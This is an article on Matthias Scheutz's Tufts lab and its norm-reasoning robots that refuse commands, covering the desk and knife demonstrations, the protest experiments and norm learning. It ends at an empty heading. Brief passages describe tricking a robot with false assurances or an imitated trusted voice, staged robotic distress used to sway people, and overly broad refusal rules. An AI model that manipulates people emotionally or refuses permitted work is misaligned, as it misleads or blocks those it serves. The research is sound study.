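# The Tufts Human-Robot Interaction Lab: Matthias Scheutz's work on robots that follow norms and refuse commands

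## The laboratory, its software and its funders

The Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University in Massachusetts builds robots that take instructions in ordinary speech, reason about whether they ought to follow them, and sometimes decline. Matthias Scheutz, a professor of cognitive and computer science, directs it. Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study and design of how people and robots deal with each other, and many universities have a group working on it. The Tufts lab is unusual in that it puts ethical reasoning inside the software that runs a working robot, next to the parts for vision and movement, and also runs experiments to find out how people react to the result. The lab names both kinds of work in its mission statement, which lists "resilient ethical task execution in open worlds" alongside language understanding and planning. The lab's best-known demonstration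 is a small robot that refuses to walk off the edge of a table.

### Norms, machine ethics and deontic logic

A norm is a shared expectation about what one should or should not do in a given context. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, Scheutz gives the example of opening his umbrella indoors during a meeting, which would plainly break a norm but violate nobody's values. For this reason he dislikes the phrase "value alignment", the usual name for making an AI system's conduct match what people value. He speaks of "norm alignment" instead, because he thinks machines have no values.

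Norms also help people understand each other. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) describe someone in a shared kitchen who asks for a mug when one clean mug and two with old coffee in them are within reach. The speaker means the clean one if they want a drink, but probably means the dirty ones if everyone is tidying up after a party. A robot without the relevant norm would have to guess.

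The field of machine ethics tries to make machines reason about the ethics of their own actions. A machine on a factory floor mostly doesn't need such reasoning, because its designer can foresee the situations it will meet and build in the right responses. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, calls this "operational morality". He told Tucker (2014), in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, that the problem gets harder when a robot meets situations its operator could not predict.

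Deontic logic offers a notation for the reasoning such a robot would need. It extends ordinary logic, which handles what is true or false, with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, usually written O, P and F. Each operator can define the others. An act p is forbidden when refraining from it is obligatory, so F(p) = O(¬p), and it is permitted when refraining is not obligatory, so P(p) = ¬O(¬p). With a context added, the kitchen rule becomes something like *serving → O(use clean items)*, which applies only while someone is serving. A robot that stores its norms in this form can look up which of them rules out a requested action, and can state that norm when a person asks why.

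### From affect to ethics

Scheutz earned a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Vienna in 1995 and another, in cognitive science and computer science, from Indiana University in 1999. In GCN's *Can we delegate moral decisions to robots?* (2014), he traced his work to a long fascination with what a mind is and how a physical system could have one. He taught at the University of Notre Dame, then at Indiana, where he ran the laboratory before moving it to Tufts.

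The lab's control software, DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect Reflection Cognition), predates the lab's time at Tufts. It had been in development for several years when it ran a robot at a 2005 competition held by AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. "Affect" refers to emotion-like states that influence which goals the robot puts first and change its voice and face. In the 2013 paper *Novel Mechanisms for Natural Human-Robot Interactions in the DIARC Architecture*, Scheutz, Briggs and colleagues acknowledged that no robot at that competition, including theirs, could show or recognize intent.

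In an early eye-tracking study, from 2010, people distributed their attention quite differently when the robot failed to make eye contact at the right moment. A 2009 experiment by Paul Schermerhorn and Scheutz was closer to the later work on refusal. It used a team task in which the robot made some decisions itself, and tested whether people would accept a robot that ignored commands to serve the team's goals. Scheutz told Tufts Now that he got into robot ethics in the mid-2000s and began implementing normative reasoning in 2014. The lab was therefore studying robots that ignored commands some years before it had robots that could cite a norm for doing so.

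### One instruction, from sound to action

DIARC consists of exchangeable components for speech, vision, memory, planning and movement. They run in parallel without a central controller, often on several computers, and send each other messages, which are logical expressions where possible. An underlying system called ADE connects the components and detects when one fails.

In *Robust Natural Language Dialogues for Instruction Tasks*, a paper from his Indiana years, Scheutz gives the example of a robot searching a building for green boxes, which stand in for wounded people. Its human team leader wants it to turn around and drive down the corridor, but changes their mind halfway through the instruction and says "go to, ah, first, no, go to the end of the hallway". The leader then tells the robot it has about seven minutes.

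A speech recognizer turns the sound into words. The recognizer that the lab described in 2013 offers a best guess at any moment during the utterance, so that other components can start before the speaker has finished. Filters strip out each "ah", and further filters in the parser discard the abandoned "first". The parser works by linking each word to the word it depends on, and it tolerates gaps, so a stray interjection does not sink the sentence. What remains becomes a short piece of logic:

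*turn(180); goto(endof(current-hallway))*

Here *turn* and *goto* are actions the robot can already perform, and *endof* is a function that picks out a place.

Objects need more care than corridors. When someone says "get the yellow block", DIARC translates "the" as a claim that exactly one such block exists:

*∃x (yellow(x) ∧ block(x) ∧ ∀y (yellow(y) ∧ block(y) → x = y))*

In the 2013 version, the vision component begins searching before the speaker finishes the phrase. If it finds two yellow blocks, the claim that there is only one is false, and the robot asks which one the person meant. If the speaker says "blocks" instead of "block", the meaning becomes a set, *{x | yellow(x) ∧ block(x)}*, and the robot plans to fetch them all.

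The robot still has to work out what the speaker wants. "Could you get me a coffee?" is grammatically a question about ability, but the speaker is making a request. Linguists call this an indirect speech act. Gordon Briggs and Scheutz wrote rules that use context to interpret such questions as requests. They also formalized social roles and obligations so that the robot could choose a suitably polite form when making requests itself.

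Behind these rules is a component that keeps track of beliefs, the speaker's as well as the robot's. One of its principles reads

*Perceives(α, o, l, t) ⇒ B(α, Perceives(α, o, l, t))*

which means that an agent α who perceives an object o at location l and time t also believes that it did. The robot applies the same principle to itself and to the person in front of it. Small words feed the model too. Someone who asks "are you at the store yet?" presumably believes that the hearer was on the way there.

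The instruction then becomes a goal, with conditions that must hold before, during and after the action. DIARC computes the goal's priority from its urgency, its expected utility and the robot's affective state. In the corridor example, the goal has a seven-minute limit, and the robot pursues it while still looking for green boxes. It replies "Okay", with the falling pitch that people use to mean "got it". Scheutz notes that people expect such an acknowledgment within a few hundred milliseconds.

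A robot should decide whether to refuse an instruction after understanding it and before adopting it as a goal. In a 2022 paper (summarized in the lab's *Towards Trusted Human-Like Artificial Teammates*), Scheutz, Ravenna Thielstrom and Mitchell Abrams distinguish three questions the robot has to answer at that point: whether the person has the authority to give the instruction, whether the robot can carry it out, and whether it should. The lab's robots already handle the question of authority in a simple way, by accepting new facts only from people they have been set up to trust.

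When the robot hears an unfamiliar verb, it can ask the person to explain the steps, then store the answer as an action it can perform and use in planning. This is called one-shot learning because the robot needs only one explanation, while other methods need a large set of examples. A 2017 paper by Scheutz, Evan Krause and colleagues extended spoken one-shot instruction to objects as well as actions, and won the best paper award at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The robot can also discover what it lacks by running a simulated copy of itself. In one video, it learns from the simulation that it cannot search visually. Once it has the missing camera, it registers the new ability and resumes the task.

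All this worked in narrow settings. Scheutz modeled his dialogues on conversations in human search teams, which contain only 712 different words, not counting "okays" and "yeahs". He wrote that robots were still "very far" from handling speech as people do.

### Who paid, and what they wanted

In 2014 the US Navy's Office of Naval Research made the largest documented grant for the ethics work, which Tucker reported as $7.5 million over five years. It funded a project on moral competence in robots under the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department program for joint university research. Scheutz led the project from Tufts, with Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Georgetown and Yale also took part.

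According to the Tufts press release *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), the researchers planned to isolate the elements of human moral competence, model them in a formal framework that others could verify, build them into DIARC, and test the robots on people. In an interview with Stacey (2014), Malle listed these elements as knowledge of a community's norms, the ability to act on them, the ability to notice when others break them, and a vocabulary for justifying oneself or apologizing. Bringsjord was responsible for a layered check in which every decision would pass through a very fast ethical screening, and only flagged decisions would go on to slower, more expressive logics.

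Scheutz gave the press the example of a robot medic carrying urgent medicine to a field hospital. On the way, it finds a Marine with a fractured leg who may bleed to death unless the robot applies traction, which will hurt badly. The robot must decide whether it may abandon its orders and whether it may cause the pain. Scheutz wanted an architecture that would let a robot override its planned actions on moral grounds, which is similar to the ability to refuse commands that the lab later built.

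Paul Bello, the Navy program director responsible for the research, presented it in his slides *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere* as a direct response to Directive 3000.09, then the Defense Department's new policy on autonomy in weapons. Earlier efforts had formalized particular regulations or rules of engagement, and Bello thought none of them showed anything like general moral competence or common sense. He wanted the discussion to move beyond targeting to disaster relief, search and rescue, and medicine, and he saw no foreseeable plan to take humans out of decisions to use lethal force. But he told Tucker that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table".

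Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and prominent critic of armed drones, had a similar worry. He told Tucker that a robot with ethical rules installed would only be following its designer's idea of ethics, since moral agency requires understanding others and knowing what it is to suffer. He thought the wounded-soldier scenario was a good one, but he would be deeply troubled if such a system were extended to weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill.

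The researchers responded in the same month, though not to Sharkey directly. Scheutz told GCN that those who deploy a robot would choose its ethical rules, and that he expected the rules to conform to national law and international humanitarian law. He also thought it critical that robots justify their decisions in terms people can understand, and not just report that an action had the highest utility. Malle told Stacey to consider the alternative, a robot that looks after an ailing parent with no grasp of politeness, respect or autonomy. "Keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical," he said. This is a good argument about care robots, but it does little to address Sharkey's worry about weapons. Scheutz's answer arguably strengthens that worry, because it leaves the choice of rules to the military.

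Others have objected to military machine ethics more broadly. In a 2016 Stars and Stripes report on Navy research, Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control doubted that a machine could learn from examples to make the judgments soldiers make before they kill, and asked who would be responsible when it went wrong. The New Republic reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had requested $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025 for a later ethics program. Weapons makers including RTX and Lockheed Martin won awards, and a philosopher from a rejected team compared the outcome to a headline in a satirical newspaper.

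None of these objections is evidence that the Navy shaped the lab's findings. The chronology is inconclusive. Scheutz's interest in robot ethics predates the MURI grant by most of a decade, but the 2013 DIARC paper already lists two Office of Naval Research grants in its acknowledgments, one of which dates to 2007, judging by its number. The acknowledgments also include the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

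The Air Force has paid for work on teamwork and on norms. Its grant FA9550-18-1-0465 went to Scheutz and five Tufts colleagues in engineering and psychology. According to Tufts University's *Artificial teammates*, they set out to classify people's mental states with machine learning and to use the results in systems that plan, communicate and act in mixed human-robot teams. A later grant, FA9550-23-1-0425, helped to fund the paper with the mugs, in which Abrams and colleagues gave 9,000 such scenes to a dozen large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text to produce text. On average, the models picked the object that fit the norm about 44% of the time, and about 71% when the prompt listed the norms. The researchers had built the scenes from those same norms, and the models, many of them small, date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the improvement gives some support to the lab's practice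 of writing norms down.

### People and projects

Two of the students who built DIARC's language abilities continued the work elsewhere, Gordon Briggs at the Naval Research Laboratory and Tom Williams at the Colorado School of Mines. Scheutz and Vasanth Sarathy, now a research assistant professor at Tufts, devised "MacGyver problems", tasks that an agent cannot solve with the actions it knows, so it has to improvise with whatever is at hand. Scheutz also studied how to design a socially assistive robot for people with Parkinson's disease, working with Jason Wilson and Linda Tickle-Degnen, an occupational therapy researcher at Tufts.

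Scheutz is also president and chief executive of Thinking Robots, according to his Robotics Summit speaker biography. The Tufts Human-Robot Interaction Lab's *Funded Projects* list has four entries, none devoted solely to ethics: handling novelty in open worlds, artificial teammates, robots that assess their own performance and recover from faults, and a version of DIARC that lets other researchers plug in their algorithms.

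As of December 2026, the Tufts Human-Robot Interaction Lab's *Our Team* page lists Scheutz, the lab manager Evan Krause and six doctoral students. Daniel Little is using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, to teach robots normative behavior. Kaveh Eskandari studies reasoning, bias and safety in LLMs. Helen Lu and Amitis Hamidi are combining generative AI with the kind of symbolic reasoning that DIARC uses.

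## A robot that refuses to walk off a table

In the lab's best-known demonstration, a small humanoid robot called a Nao stands on an office desk. A person tells it to walk forward, and it refuses because the desk ends just ahead. *Sorry, I Can’t Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) explains the reasoning behind the refusal. Robots could already refuse an order because they lacked the knowledge or ability to carry it out. People also refuse because they have no obligation to the speaker or think the act is wrong, and Briggs and Scheutz wanted one mechanism that could handle every kind of reason for refusing.

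They start by separating understanding from acceptance. A hearer can understand "Could you deliver the package?" perfectly well and still say no. Before a robot accepts a directive, meaning any utterance meant to get it to do something, five felicity conditions should hold:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do X.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do X, both normally and at the moment.
3. Goal priority and timing: it can do X right now.
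4. Social role and obligation: its role obliges it to do X.
5. Normative permissibility: doing X would violate no norm.

One short rule covers obligation and permissibility together:

*obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)*

An agent α adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to bring φ about and no permission to leave φ undone. The obligation comes from social roles. If a superior wants φ, the robot must pursue φ, unless φ is one of the goals that only an administrator can order. The permission comes from safety:

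*unsafe(φ) ⇒ ∀α: per(α, ¬φ)*

If φ might harm any agent, the robot included, then everyone may leave φ undone.

Briggs and Scheutz treat the obligation to do something and the permission to skip it as separate facts with separate sources. A superior can therefore oblige the robot to do something that it may skip for safety reasons, and in that case safety takes priority. The goal rule would look redundant under the standard definitions of deontic logic, in which an obligatory act is one that nobody may omit.

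Danger, then, gives the robot permission to refuse an order but does not forbid the act. Similarly, a firefighter may be allowed to stay out of a collapsing building without being banned from going in. The robot's goal rule, however, applies only when it has no permission to refuse, so it always refuses when it is allowed to.

### From "Walk forward" to "I will catch you"

The person first tells the robot to sit down and then to stand up, and it says "Okay" and obeys both times. The person then says "Walk forward", which DIARC translates into a wish that the robot move one meter. The robot adopts this goal because the person has the necessary authority and it so far believes nothing about danger. The script for walking switches on the sonar, which detects no surface ahead, and the action fails. The robot now believes that there is no support ahead and that this is why the action failed. It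 answers, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The robot has only reported a failed action here and has not done any ethical reasoning yet.

The person repeats the order. This time the belief about the missing support brings another rule into play. If *E* stands for *hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))*, it reads

*ahead(noSupport) ∧ ¬∃exception(E) ⇒ E*

Because there is no support ahead and no exception on record, moving one meter may harm the robot. That makes the goal unsafe, and the robot is allowed not to pursue unsafe goals. It doesn't adopt the goal and says, "But, it is unsafe."

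The person says, "I will catch you." This supplies the exception, so the robot no longer infers that walking forward will cause harm. It therefore loses its permission to refuse and has only the obligation to obey. When the person says "Walk forward" again, the robot says "Okay" and walks. Briggs and Scheutz do not explain why the sonar check that stopped the first attempt does not stop this one.

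A bigger weakness is that the robot takes the person's word. Its rules don't require it to check whether the person is honest or close enough to catch it. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) defend this kind of refusal with the case of someone who orders a robot off a cliff. If the order is a mistake, an objection alerts the person, and if it is malicious, a refusal protects the robot's owner. This is a sound argument for refusing, but a malicious person could still get the 2015 robot to walk off the table by falsely promising to catch it.

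### Four checks and a knife

*Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) reorganizes the conditions into four checks that the robot runs in order: authorization, capability, obligation and normative conformity. Capability combines knowledge and capacity. Timing now falls under obligation, because a more urgent duty can take precedence. Authority is now a separate check and comes first, so a supermarket robot need not follow a stranger to the parking lot, though it might still take a stranger's advice that an aisle is blocked.

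They filmed one dialogue for each check, with the robots running autonomously. In the authorization dialogue, a person asks for a mug that the robot's database lists as Ravenna's. The robot refuses because nobody may use another person's belongings without permission. In the capability dialogue, a person asks a robot with no legs to do a squat. The robot refuses because it does not know how, so the person teaches it in four steps: raise your arms, crouch, stand up, lower your arms. The robot accepts the lesson but refuses again because it does not know how to crouch.

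In the obligation dialogue, a person tells a robot without rear sensors to walk backward. The robot declines because it cannot check what is behind it. The person says the area is safe, but the robot replies that it cannot know this "because I do not trust you".

The robot on the desk would have believed the same assurance. The 2022 rule about trusted sources stops a stranger from persuading the robot to put itself in danger, but someone could still imitate a trusted person's voice. Scheutz and colleagues add that their system would currently tell an untrusted person whom it trusts, which makes imitation easier.

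The knife dialogue illustrates normative conformity. A robot is holding a knife, with a person in front of it. The person tells it to raise its arms, and it does, because it can derive no violation from doing so. Then the person says, "Now release the knife." All the conditions of the following rule now hold, where *K* is short for *hasEffect(did(A, releaseObject(knife)), possible(did(harm(A, Y))))*:

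*raised(A, arms) ∧ holding(A, knife) ∧ infront(A, Y) ∧ human(Y) → K*

If an agent A has its arms raised and holds a knife in front of a human Y, then letting go might harm Y. A more general rule turns possible harm into a verdict about safety:

*∃Y hasEffect(did(A, X), possible(did(harm(A, Y)))) → isUnsafe(did(A, X))*

Every action the robot can perform has the precondition *not(isUnsafe(did(A, X)))*. Releasing the knife doesn't meet this precondition, and the robot says, "I should not release it, because releasing it is unsafe."

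This rule forbids a dangerous action, whereas the rule on the desk only permitted the robot to refuse one. But the robot refuses only what its rules cover. It raised a knife in front of its instructor without objecting because it had no rule against that.

### Giving the real reason

In 2015, the robot used a hand-crafted function to look up which facts had caused a refusal. By 2022, it could take the reason from its own inference. When a rule blocks an action, the reason is the set of facts that satisfied the rule's conditions. In the mug case, the mug belongs to Ravenna and she has not given permission, and a language component turns these facts into a "because" clause. The knife case involves a chain of rules, and the robot cites only the conclusion that releasing the knife is unsafe. It could mention the possible harm if someone asked why.

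Scheutz and colleagues keep the reasons short partly because of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include being brief and saying no more than the listener needs. They also cite the lab's empirical work on explanations (Thielstrom and others, 2020) to support leaving out the intermediate steps. When something breaks, DIARC can inspect its own components to find the cause and report it. Scheutz and colleagues argue that neural networks lack this access. An explanation that someone constructs for a network afterwards may have nothing to do with what drove its behavior.

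That is an advantage, but an accurate report of an inference can still mislead. The robot that refuses to squat says it does not know how to crouch, and its knowledge base does lack an entry for crouching. An instructor might reasonably respond by starting to teach it, when the actual problem is that the robot has no legs.

A robot can also offend people by accurately stating why it refused. Scheutz and colleagues call "I do not trust you" painfully transparent, and suggest that the robot could instead explain that it believes only what certain people tell it. They do not want it to hide the reason. A robot has no reputation of its own to protect, so in their view it can admit failures and turn down requests without the embarrassment that makes people evasive.

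### Whether people give way

A robot's objection may achieve little if the person insists. The lab began testing this before it built the robot on the desk. In *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (2012), Briggs and Scheutz asked Tufts students to try out a robot that understood spoken commands. Each student was to have it knock down towers of aluminum cans. There were three towers, and the robot had to knock down at least one, but the more cans it knocked over, the better. While the student waited, the robot placed the last can on the red tower, cheered, and said it was very proud of its work.

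If the student then ordered the robot to knock down the red tower, the robot pointed out that it had just built the tower. After the second order, it said it had worked really hard. After the third, it said "Please, no!", knelt and made sobbing noises. After the fourth, it gave in and walked slowly toward the tower with its head down.

Later experiments varied the robot. *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2014) added a version in which the protesting robot had only watched another robot build the tower. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared a Nao with a modified iRobot Create, which looks nothing like a person. *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, 2015) compared spoken protest with text on a laptop screen, where a crying emoticon replaced the sobs.

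| Experiment | Condition | People | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest or none (2012) | No protest | 10 | 0 (0%) |
| Protest or none (2012) | Builder protests | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Follow-up (2012) | Builder protests | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| Different robot (2014) | Onlooker protests | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Appearance (2014) | Humanoid onlooker | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| Appearance (2014) | Non-humanoid onlooker | 14 | 3 (21%) |
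| Spoken or written (2015) | Spoken protest | 21 | 8 (38%) |
| Spoken or written (2015) | Written protest | 21 | 11 (52%) |

Of the 106 people assigned to a protesting robot, 45 left the tower standing, though one of them never tried to knock it down and so never encountered the protest. The robot's identity, its appearance and the form of its protest made no significant difference. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz conclude that speech may be slightly more persuasive than text, but text did better in their own counts.

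The groups are small, and only ten people faced a robot that did not protest. The comparison with those ten was statistically significant (p = 0.043). People who faced the protest were also less comfortable giving the order, averaging 5.0 on a nine-point comfort scale, against 8.5 in the control group. Protest probably has some effect, but it is harder to tell which part of it matters, because the robot always combined a justification with a show of distress. None of these experiments included a robot that refused without giving a reason, a gap that Briggs and colleagues acknowledge. In the appearance experiment, six people explained why they had spared the tower. Five mentioned guilt or the robot's distress, and the sixth doubted that the robot would ever knock it down.

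The stakes were also low, since knocking down cans is hardly immoral and the students had little to gain from it. Hidden experimenters listened in and controlled the robots, a method known as Wizard of Oz, so the robots did no reasoning of their own. One student rebuilt a yellow tower in front of the red one, hoping to trick the robot into knocking down both. An autonomous robot would have to recognize such a trick itself.

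In their 2014 paper, Briggs and Scheutz warn that a robot's displays of distress upset people and could steer them into harm as well as away from it. They ask designers to weigh the harm a display might prevent against the harm it might do. One participant admitted to being "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation" than expected. The robot's sobbing was an act, which strengthens the concern and is hard to reconcile with the lab's later insistence that a robot should always give its true reasons. A plain refusal that cites a norm would be a better test of the 2022 design.

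### How to word a refusal

Much of the research on how robots word refusals comes from Briggs, Williams and their colleagues. Briggs and colleagues describe an online experiment in which 58 people watched a robot refuse either a mild request, for a hint in a board game, or a serious one, to check another player's wallet for money. The robot either asked whether the person should be asking for that or told them it was wrong. Viewers found the refusal's harshness appropriate only when it matched the seriousness of the request. The robot's likeability clearly fell only when it rebuked someone for wanting a hint, so a robot that is unsure should probably use the gentler wording.

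A follow-up study with 118 people complicates the advice. After a strong refusal, men liked a male-presenting robot more and a female-presenting robot less. A robot that adjusted its wording to please its listeners would reproduce that bias.

A gentle refusal should still be clear. In *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2026), Mott, Smith and colleagues asked 200 people online to rate a robot's answers to requests that ranged from a prank to tampering with a colleague's pay. They rated direct answers, whether blunt or formally polite, as more effective and more appropriate than chummy or evasive ones. Formally polite answers did best, averaging 6.1 out of 7 for appropriateness, while hints averaged 5.1. The results support those of an earlier experiment with only 31 students. One participant complained that the robot "didn't even give a yes or no". The lab's formula, "I should not do X because Y",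 is direct in the way people preferred.

The order of the lab's checks matches people's preferences less well. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied orders that are both wrong and hard to carry out, such as throwing a cup of hot coffee at a sleeping woman. Across 291 choices by 97 people, participants preferred the moral reason alone 132 times and the moral reason plus the robot's inability 126 times. They chose inability alone only 13 times, less often than no reason at all (20 times). The 2022 robot checks capability before norms. If it stops at the first failed check, it will explain only that it can't throw, which is the kind of answer participants chose least often.

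LLMs offer another way to produce refusals. In 2021, Briggs and colleagues warned against relying purely on neural text generation in robots, partly because models such as GPT-3 were so inaccurate. Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, gave GPT-4 eight scenarios in which someone asks a robot to violate a norm, and had it rank five possible replies. It never put the compliant reply among its top three, but it favored different reasons from those people gave. Models have improved greatly since then, so the mismatch may have shrunk. Participants tended to rate GPT-4's answers as appropriate despite the mismatch, so people's approval is weak evidence that a robot refused for the right reason.

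### Where the rules run out

People wrote the norms in these demonstrations by hand, along with the conditions that trigger them. Briggs and Scheutz describe their 2015 dialogues as proof-of-concept and call for systematic tests across many combinations of orders and circumstances. The 2022 paper added better dialogues but no such tests. The protest experiments don't provide them either, because they studied people with robots that could not reason about norms.

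Scheutz and colleagues call the general problem of deciding which requests to carry out "AI-hard", a term for problems that seem to require general intelligence. The robot would have to foresee long-term effects and risks to people who are not present, and the person giving the order usually wants it done immediately. The researchers suggest that a robot short of time could either refuse whenever there is any chance of a violation or admit that it has not thought the request through.

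A robot that refused every command that might lead to a violation would be nearly useless. The desk rule and the knife rule both apply whenever harm is possible, regardless of how likely or serious it is. This works for a robot with only a few rules. But carrying hot coffee across a room could also harm someone, and a robot with a similar rule for that would have to stop serving coffee.

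## How a robot could learn norms and handle conflicts between them

To do more than refuse whenever harm is possible, a robot needs many more norms and a way to weigh them against each other. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, argues that robots will have to learn these norms because people may have too many to program in advance, and because norms vary between cultures and over time. Learning them from people raises another problem, because people may not hold a robot to the norms they apply to each other.

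### A robot and a human in the same dilemma

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) used a version of the trolley dilemma to compare how people judge humans and robots. Someone can do nothing and let four people die, or sacrifice one person to save them. In two online experiments with 316 people in total, participants judged either a human or a robot in this position. They expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot, and blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They generally thought the human was permitted to sacrifice the one person, but blamed the human more for doing so than for doing nothing.

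Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found further evidence of this asymmetry in three more studies. People blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action. But in three studies of a national security dilemma, reported in *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz found that people seemed to apply the same norms to artificial agents as to humans, yet still gave them different amounts of blame. The evidence is therefore more consistent for a difference in blame than for a difference in norms.

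Scheutz and Malle want such findings to inform the moral and legal requirements for robots that can take or save lives, so that the robots' actions are as acceptable to people as possible. Public acceptance is a weak standard for lethal decisions, because participants in an online experiment can agree about blame and still be wrong about who should die.

### What people allow in a library

Most norms concern smaller matters, such as whether one may talk in a library. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) used photographs to collect such norms for *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, which the Navy's MURI grant helped fund. The photographs showed eight scenes, including a library, a jogging path and a public bathroom, and each of 100 people saw four of them. They had 60 seconds per picture to type everything that one is allowed to do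 there. Others typed what one is not allowed to do, or what one is supposed to do.

People agreed on the most obvious permissions. For the library, 84% mentioned reading, and for the jogging path, 87% mentioned walking. Their answers were also specific to the place. Among the seven most common permissions for each scene, 56 in all, only five actions appeared in more than one scene.

The researchers then asked 360 other people to judge 14 actions per scene. Half came from that scene's own list and half from the lists for other scenes. People accepted 97.2% of a scene's own permissions and 66.1% of the borrowed ones. In the library, they accepted only 43% of the borrowed actions, which included running, eating and washing one's hands.

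A robot therefore has to store the place along with the action, rather than storing "running is allowed" as a general fact. People agreed less about prohibitions and were slower to think of them, which is less encouraging for robots that refuse commands, since they rely heavily on prohibitions.

### A norm with a range of uncertainty

A robot that estimates a 50% probability that people may talk in a library might have asked a thousand people and found them evenly split, or it might have asked nobody. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle distinguish these cases by giving each norm an interval *[α, β]* instead of a single probability. They use Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that can leave some of the weight uncommitted. α is the degree of belief in the norm that the evidence supports, and β is the norm's plausibility,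 which is 1 minus the belief in its opposite. A robot with no evidence about a norm starts at [0, 1].

Each new answer moves both ends of the interval:

*α(new) = p₁ · α(old) + p₂ · α(answer)*

*β(new) = p₁ · β(old) + p₂ · β(answer)*

Here *p₁* is the weight on what the robot already believed, *p₂* is the weight on the new answer, and the two add up to 1. A clear "yes" counts as 1 in both lines and a clear "no" as 0, so a "yes" raises the lower end, a "no" lowers the upper end, and both shrink the gap.

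In the experiment, 42% of people said that talking was allowed in the library, and the algorithm learned the interval [0.27, 0.64]. The width of the interval, 0.37, is the weight the algorithm still gives to the robot's initial ignorance. It gives the other 0.63 to people's answers, and 42% of that is about 0.27, the lower end of the interval. The algorithm had no data on drinking in the library, so that interval stayed at [0, 1].

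Sarathy and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to imperfect agreement among people, but their figures don't fit this explanation. Everyone agreed that reading was allowed in the library, and the algorithm learned [0.63, 1.0], which is as wide as the interval for talking. Disagreement moves the interval without widening it. The width depends on how much evidence the robot has. It is still useful because a robot with a wide interval has a reason to ask someone.

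A narrow interval can also be wrong. The researchers simulated a robot that moves from the library into a boardroom, where everyone thought talking was fine. Near the door, the robot can't be sure which room it is in, so it counts its observations toward the norms of both. Its interval for talking in the library ends up as [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower than the one above but excludes the true figure of 42%. The simulation also used survey answers as observations, so it skipped the difficult step of working out from a camera image what people are doing and whether anyone minds.

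### The case against inferring rewards

A rival approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot isn't given norms but learns what people want by inferring the reward that would explain their behavior. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark had proposed it as a route to value alignment, partly because explicit rules seemed too rigid to work in many different settings. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that this method is not enough to make a machine ethical.

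Their main complaint is that a system that has only inferred a reward is opaque. A person standing in line can say that they want a ticket, or explain that this is how lines work. The system can't give such a reason, and nobody can find a faulty norm in it and correct it. Behavior is also a poor guide to norms, because people can follow the same norm in different ways. One person who sees a patient in pain calls a nurse, and another rushes over to hold the patient's hand.

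Learners also copy bad conduct. In one example, a shop sells a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to the agent, and the penalty for getting caught stealing it is equivalent to $100. Buying the trinket gains the agent $30. Stealing it gains an average of $60 minus $100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing is more profitable whenever that chance is below 30%. A system that learned from such an agent would learn to shoplift. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen to any system that learns morality by observation, but they object that an opaque system is harder to retrain afterwards, for instance by talking to it.

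Their most technical argument concerns rules that depend on history. The example is abstract, but it amounts to a patrol between two rooms joined by a corridor. A robot that enters the corridor from either room must go on to the other, so the right move depends on where it has just been. For any reward function defined on these three places, some best policy always makes the same move in the corridor, and that policy breaks a norm half the time. A reward that made both moves equally good would allow the patrol, but also allow the robot to turn back.

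An ordinary reward function can handle the patrol if the robot has a memory, so that being in the corridor after leaving the first room counts as a different state from being there after leaving the second. This is a good defense of reward learning, but Arnold and colleagues anticipate it. A robot that remembered everything would never be in the same state twice, so it could not generalize from experience. To remember only what mattered, it would need some way to decide what matters, and inverse reinforcement learning doesn't supply one.

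That is true, but someone has to choose what goes into the state of any such system, and the lab's own planner adds this sort of memory. The argument shows that reward learning needs help keeping track of history, but not that rewards can't express norms. The complaint about opacity is stronger, because adding a memory doesn't fix it.

Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the robot still learns from rewards, but only among the actions that best satisfy its explicit norms. Their example is a 3 × 3 grid with two goals. A norm forbids the upper-left square, which holds the easier goal to reach, so the learner goes to the other goal.

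When Scheutz argued for the term "norm alignment" in 2024, he told Tufts Now that he would first give a robot the law and broad principles, such as not stealing and being polite, and then have it learn local norms. Aligning a robot with norms is a smaller task than aligning it with values, since a robot can wait its turn in a line without knowing why people do. But a community's norms can be as unjust as any training data, and a robot that starts with the law still needs a way to decide what to do when a local norm conflicts with a broad principle.

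### Broken glass and a phone call

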